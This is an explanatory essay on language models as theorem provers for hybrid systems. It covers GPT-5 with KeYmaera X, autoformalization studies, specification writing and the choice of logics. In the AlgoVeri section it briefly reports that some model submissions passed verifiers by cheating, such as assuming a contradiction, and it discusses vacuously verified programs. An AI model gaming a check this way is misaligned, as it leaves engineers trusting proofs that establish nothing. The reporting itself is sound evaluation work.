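Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL and dGL. GPT-5 first analyses the model, including which player controls each choice. The system then repeats three steps:

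1. GPT-5 proposes a *tactic*, a script that tells KeYmaera X which proof rules to apply.
2. KeYmaera X runs the tactic. If this completes the proof, the search ends. Otherwise, KeYmaera X reports where the proof failed.
3. GPT-5 summarises the findings so far and suggests what to try next. Its next proposal starts from this summary.

KeYmaera X's core still checks every step, so a bad tactic can only waste money. Kabra and colleagues tested the system on five problems:

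| Problem | What the system must prove | Cost of two proof searches | Cost of finding a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Both populations can stay above their minimums | $12.00 (failed), $3.60 | $2.80 |
| Train | It can stop in time, using air brakes that take effect gradually | $7.00, $5.20 | $5.50 |
| Chemical reactor | It never overheats, whatever its controller does | $2.00, $3.70 | $0.70 |
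| Nuclear coolant | It absorbs enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant | $6.90, $5.80 | $10.00 (whole budget) |
| Linked oscillators | The sum of their positions can stay below a limit | $3.30, $5.50 | $0.70 |

Each problem had two searches, each made up of four parallel runs sharing a $12 budget. The system proved all five claims, whereas KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. When the researchers replaced the summary with a full list of past attempts, the system proved only two. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof, while each successful search took 17 to 47 minutes.

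These problems were hard for existing tools, but all five claims were true, so the test provides no evidence about what happens when an engineer asks for a proof of a false claim.

### The predator-prey proof

The predator-prey problem has *x* prey and *y* predators, which change according to

*x*′ = *ax* − *bxy*, *y*′ = *dxy* − *gy*.

Prey multiply at rate *a*, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on *b*. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate that depends on *d*, and die at rate *g*. A forestry department must keep both populations above set minimums. It has occasional chances to add animals but can never remove any. An opponent decides how many chances the department gets and how long it must wait between them.

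The populations stop changing when *x* = *g*/*d* and *y* = *a*/*b*. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1, *d* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.5, this happens at 50 prey and 10 predators. A department that starts with 30 prey and 8 predators can add 20 prey and 2 predators, and the populations then stay constant however long it has to wait.

GPT-5 had to turn this idea into a proof with three main parts:

- **An invariant.** Each population is at least its minimum and at most its balance value. The upper limit matters because the department cannot correct a population that is too large.
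- **A choice for the department.** It adds *g*/*d* − *x* prey and *a*/*b* − *y* predators. The invariant ensures that neither number is negative.
- **A proof that balanced populations stay balanced.** The usual differential invariant rule does not work directly on *x* = *g*/*d*, because the prey's rate of change is zero only if the predators are also at their balance value. The tactic instead uses a rarer rule called *differential radical invariants*. If a quantity starts at zero, and so do its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on up to an order that the prover can calculate, the quantity stays at zero.

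The problem's assumptions put both balance values at or above the minimums, so the department always wins. The finished tactic has 49 lines, including several steps that prove 1 = 1 to get around a bug in KeYmaera X.

The proof also assumes that the department counts animals exactly. If it adds one prey too few, the populations cycle around the balance point and the number of prey sometimes falls below *g*/*d*. The assumptions allow the required minimum to equal *g*/*d*, and in that case the error violates the requirement.

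Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find controllers and any missing starting conditions. The user describes the desired strategy in ordinary language, and the system works backwards from the end of the game to find what must be true before each step. The system calculates the easy conditions. GPT-5 guesses the conditions for loops, choices and differential equations, and a prover checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 either tries a harder proof or revises an earlier guess.

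This method solved four of the five problems. The unsolved one was presumably the coolant system, since it used up its whole budget. An earlier tool solved none, and a version of the method without the recovery step solved two.

### Newer results in mathematics

AI theorem proving has advanced quickly since GPT-5. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a general-purpose proof checker whose language can express most of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in early September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which covers tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

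AI systems also find new proofs. On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was complete the next day. OpenAI published both versions alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Such proofs can be cheap to find. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would have cost about $2,000 in total.

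Hybrid systems may benefit less than mathematics at first, because there are far fewer KeYmaera X proofs than Lean proofs online for language models to learn from. But GPT-5 succeeded with a guide to the tactic language in its prompt, so the shortage is not a complete barrier. Researchers have also built dL and similar methods into general-purpose provers, which could make it easier for language models to apply skills learned from mathematics to hybrid systems.

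### Writing the model

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), tested language models on writing dGL models for 20 motion problems adapted from university physics texts. A program worked out the conditions under which each dGL model's claim was true and compared them with the textbook answer. With solved examples in the prompt and the best of five attempts counted, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent.

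For the six problems that no model solved, the best attempts may have been correct but were too complex for the checker. Some problems involved optimisation, which created too many cases, or several phases of motion. Others had equations that the checker could not handle, such as those for three drones chasing one another in a shrinking triangle. The 70 per cent success rate may therefore understate modelling skill. An engineer would still get a lower rate, because they have no textbook answer for picking the best of five attempts.

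One example shows how easily a plausible model can be wrong. A point covers half of a distance at speed *v*₀. It spends half the remaining time at *v*₁ and the other half at *v*₂. Its average speed is

2*v*₀(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(2*v*₀ + *v*₁ + *v*₂),

which is 15 metres per second if the three speeds are 10, 20 and 40.

In the dGL model, Angel decides how long each phase lasts and must pass tests on the distances and times. She wins if an object moving at the proposed average speed finishes in the same place as the point. After the first phase, the faulty model assigns *d*ₕ := *x*, which records the distance covered so far as half the total. Angel can therefore let every phase last zero seconds. The object and the point then stay where they started, and she passes every test and wins whether the proposed average is 15 or 500.

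Replacing the assignment with the test ?*d*ₕ = *x* fixes this, because Angel must now cover a half-distance chosen beforehand. The textbook formula still needs unstated assumptions, including that the distance is not zero. The checker exposed these problems only because it had the expected answer.

These scores are dated because the language models are from 2024 and 2025. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes one study in which GPT-4 never wrote a formal model that compiled at the first attempt, and another in which GPT-5 did well on syntax. Open-weight models still have trouble with syntax. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 of them produced valid syntax in at most 26.6 per cent of attempts, even with the best of four prompting methods.

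Getting the meaning right is harder. Djaffal and colleagues found that, for simple games, most of the models were consistent but did not match the reference.

### Writing the specification

AI systems do well when someone else supplies the specification. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) used AI to verify 725 of 782 benchmark programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier automates much of the proof. The task was mainly to fill in missing hints such as invariants.

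*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task of writing specifications for 164 short programs. To pass, a specification had to accept known correct results and reject wrong ones. An AI prover supplied the proofs. Scores ranged from 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. But the same prover could confirm that human-written specifications accepted all the correct results in only 30 per cent of cases, so weak proving probably caused many of the failures. Invalid syntax was another common cause. The strongest models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better on both.

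A system can also achieve a high verification rate when its programs lack specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing system that writes Dafny programs. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one set of simple tasks. Of those, 94.7 per cent contained no *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of the result. The verifier had checked other properties, such as whether the programs terminate. The system's example prompt had no postcondition either, so this result is weak evidence of whether Claude could have written one.

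Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a link to a separate specification, but 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two benchmarks. A weak specification can cause such failures. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass verification.

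Checking that a formal statement matches the intended one is also a problem in mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians can make this check against a published problem, whereas an engineer's requirement may exist only in a conversation. Experiments with human readers also suggest that people often miss mistakes in the formal version of a requirement.

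### The limits that remain

A language model connected to a proof checker is still a computer program, so every undecidability result applies to it. It may prove that a particular car is safe, but no future version can decide safety for every hybrid automaton or approximate reachability for every POMDP.

Some limits on speed are only conjectured, which makes them less secure. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This widely accepted conjecture held that a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time. By contrast, the doubly exponential worst case for quantifier elimination in real arithmetic is a theorem. For some formulas, any equivalent without "for all" and "there exists" takes at least that long to write down.

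AI can often avoid the worst case by choosing a better proof. The predator-prey tactic divides the arithmetic into small claims that an automatic solver can handle. This approach fails when a proof needs one large formula that cannot be usefully divided.

### Are expressive logics now the better choice?

People could reasonably conclude that engineers should now use the most expressive logic available. The main disadvantage of dL was the expert time it required, and a search costing less than $10 has now replaced three days of that time. A dL proof can also cover every permitted train weight or braking force at once. Restricted languages lose detail that better AI does not restore, such as a car's exact distance from an obstacle, and decidable languages don't always save computation.

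On the other side, AI also makes automated tools more useful. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, gave language models the same 77 textbook algorithms to implement and verify in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The table gives the share that passed both the verifier and a check that the program used the requested algorithm:

| Language model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
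|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

In Dafny, the AI models could focus on the logic of the program, while in Lean they also had to find the individual proof steps. Some submissions passed the verifier by cheating, for instance by assuming a contradiction.

This is good evidence that automation helped language models in early 2026, but the gap may have narrowed since the summer's advances in Lean. The test also used identical specifications in all three languages, which made some specifications awkward in Lean. Verus also automates much of the proof, but its strict rules about memory kept scores low. All three languages are expressive enough to be undecidable, so the comparison does not directly support using restricted fragments.

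A stronger argument for restricted languages is that they make failed proofs easier to interpret. A decision procedure for timed automata eventually returns yes or no, and a no can come with a run that shows the mistake. If $24 of GPT-5 usage produces no dL proof, the claim may be false, or the proof may need another dollar or a cleverer invariant. An engineer can also ask the system to search for a counterexample, but that search may fail too.

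Easier proof search makes expressive logics much more attractive when engineers have good reason to believe a claim and a simpler model would lose too much detail. Expressive logics are not better in every case, because a restricted language is still very useful early in a design, when many claims are false and engineers need to find out why.
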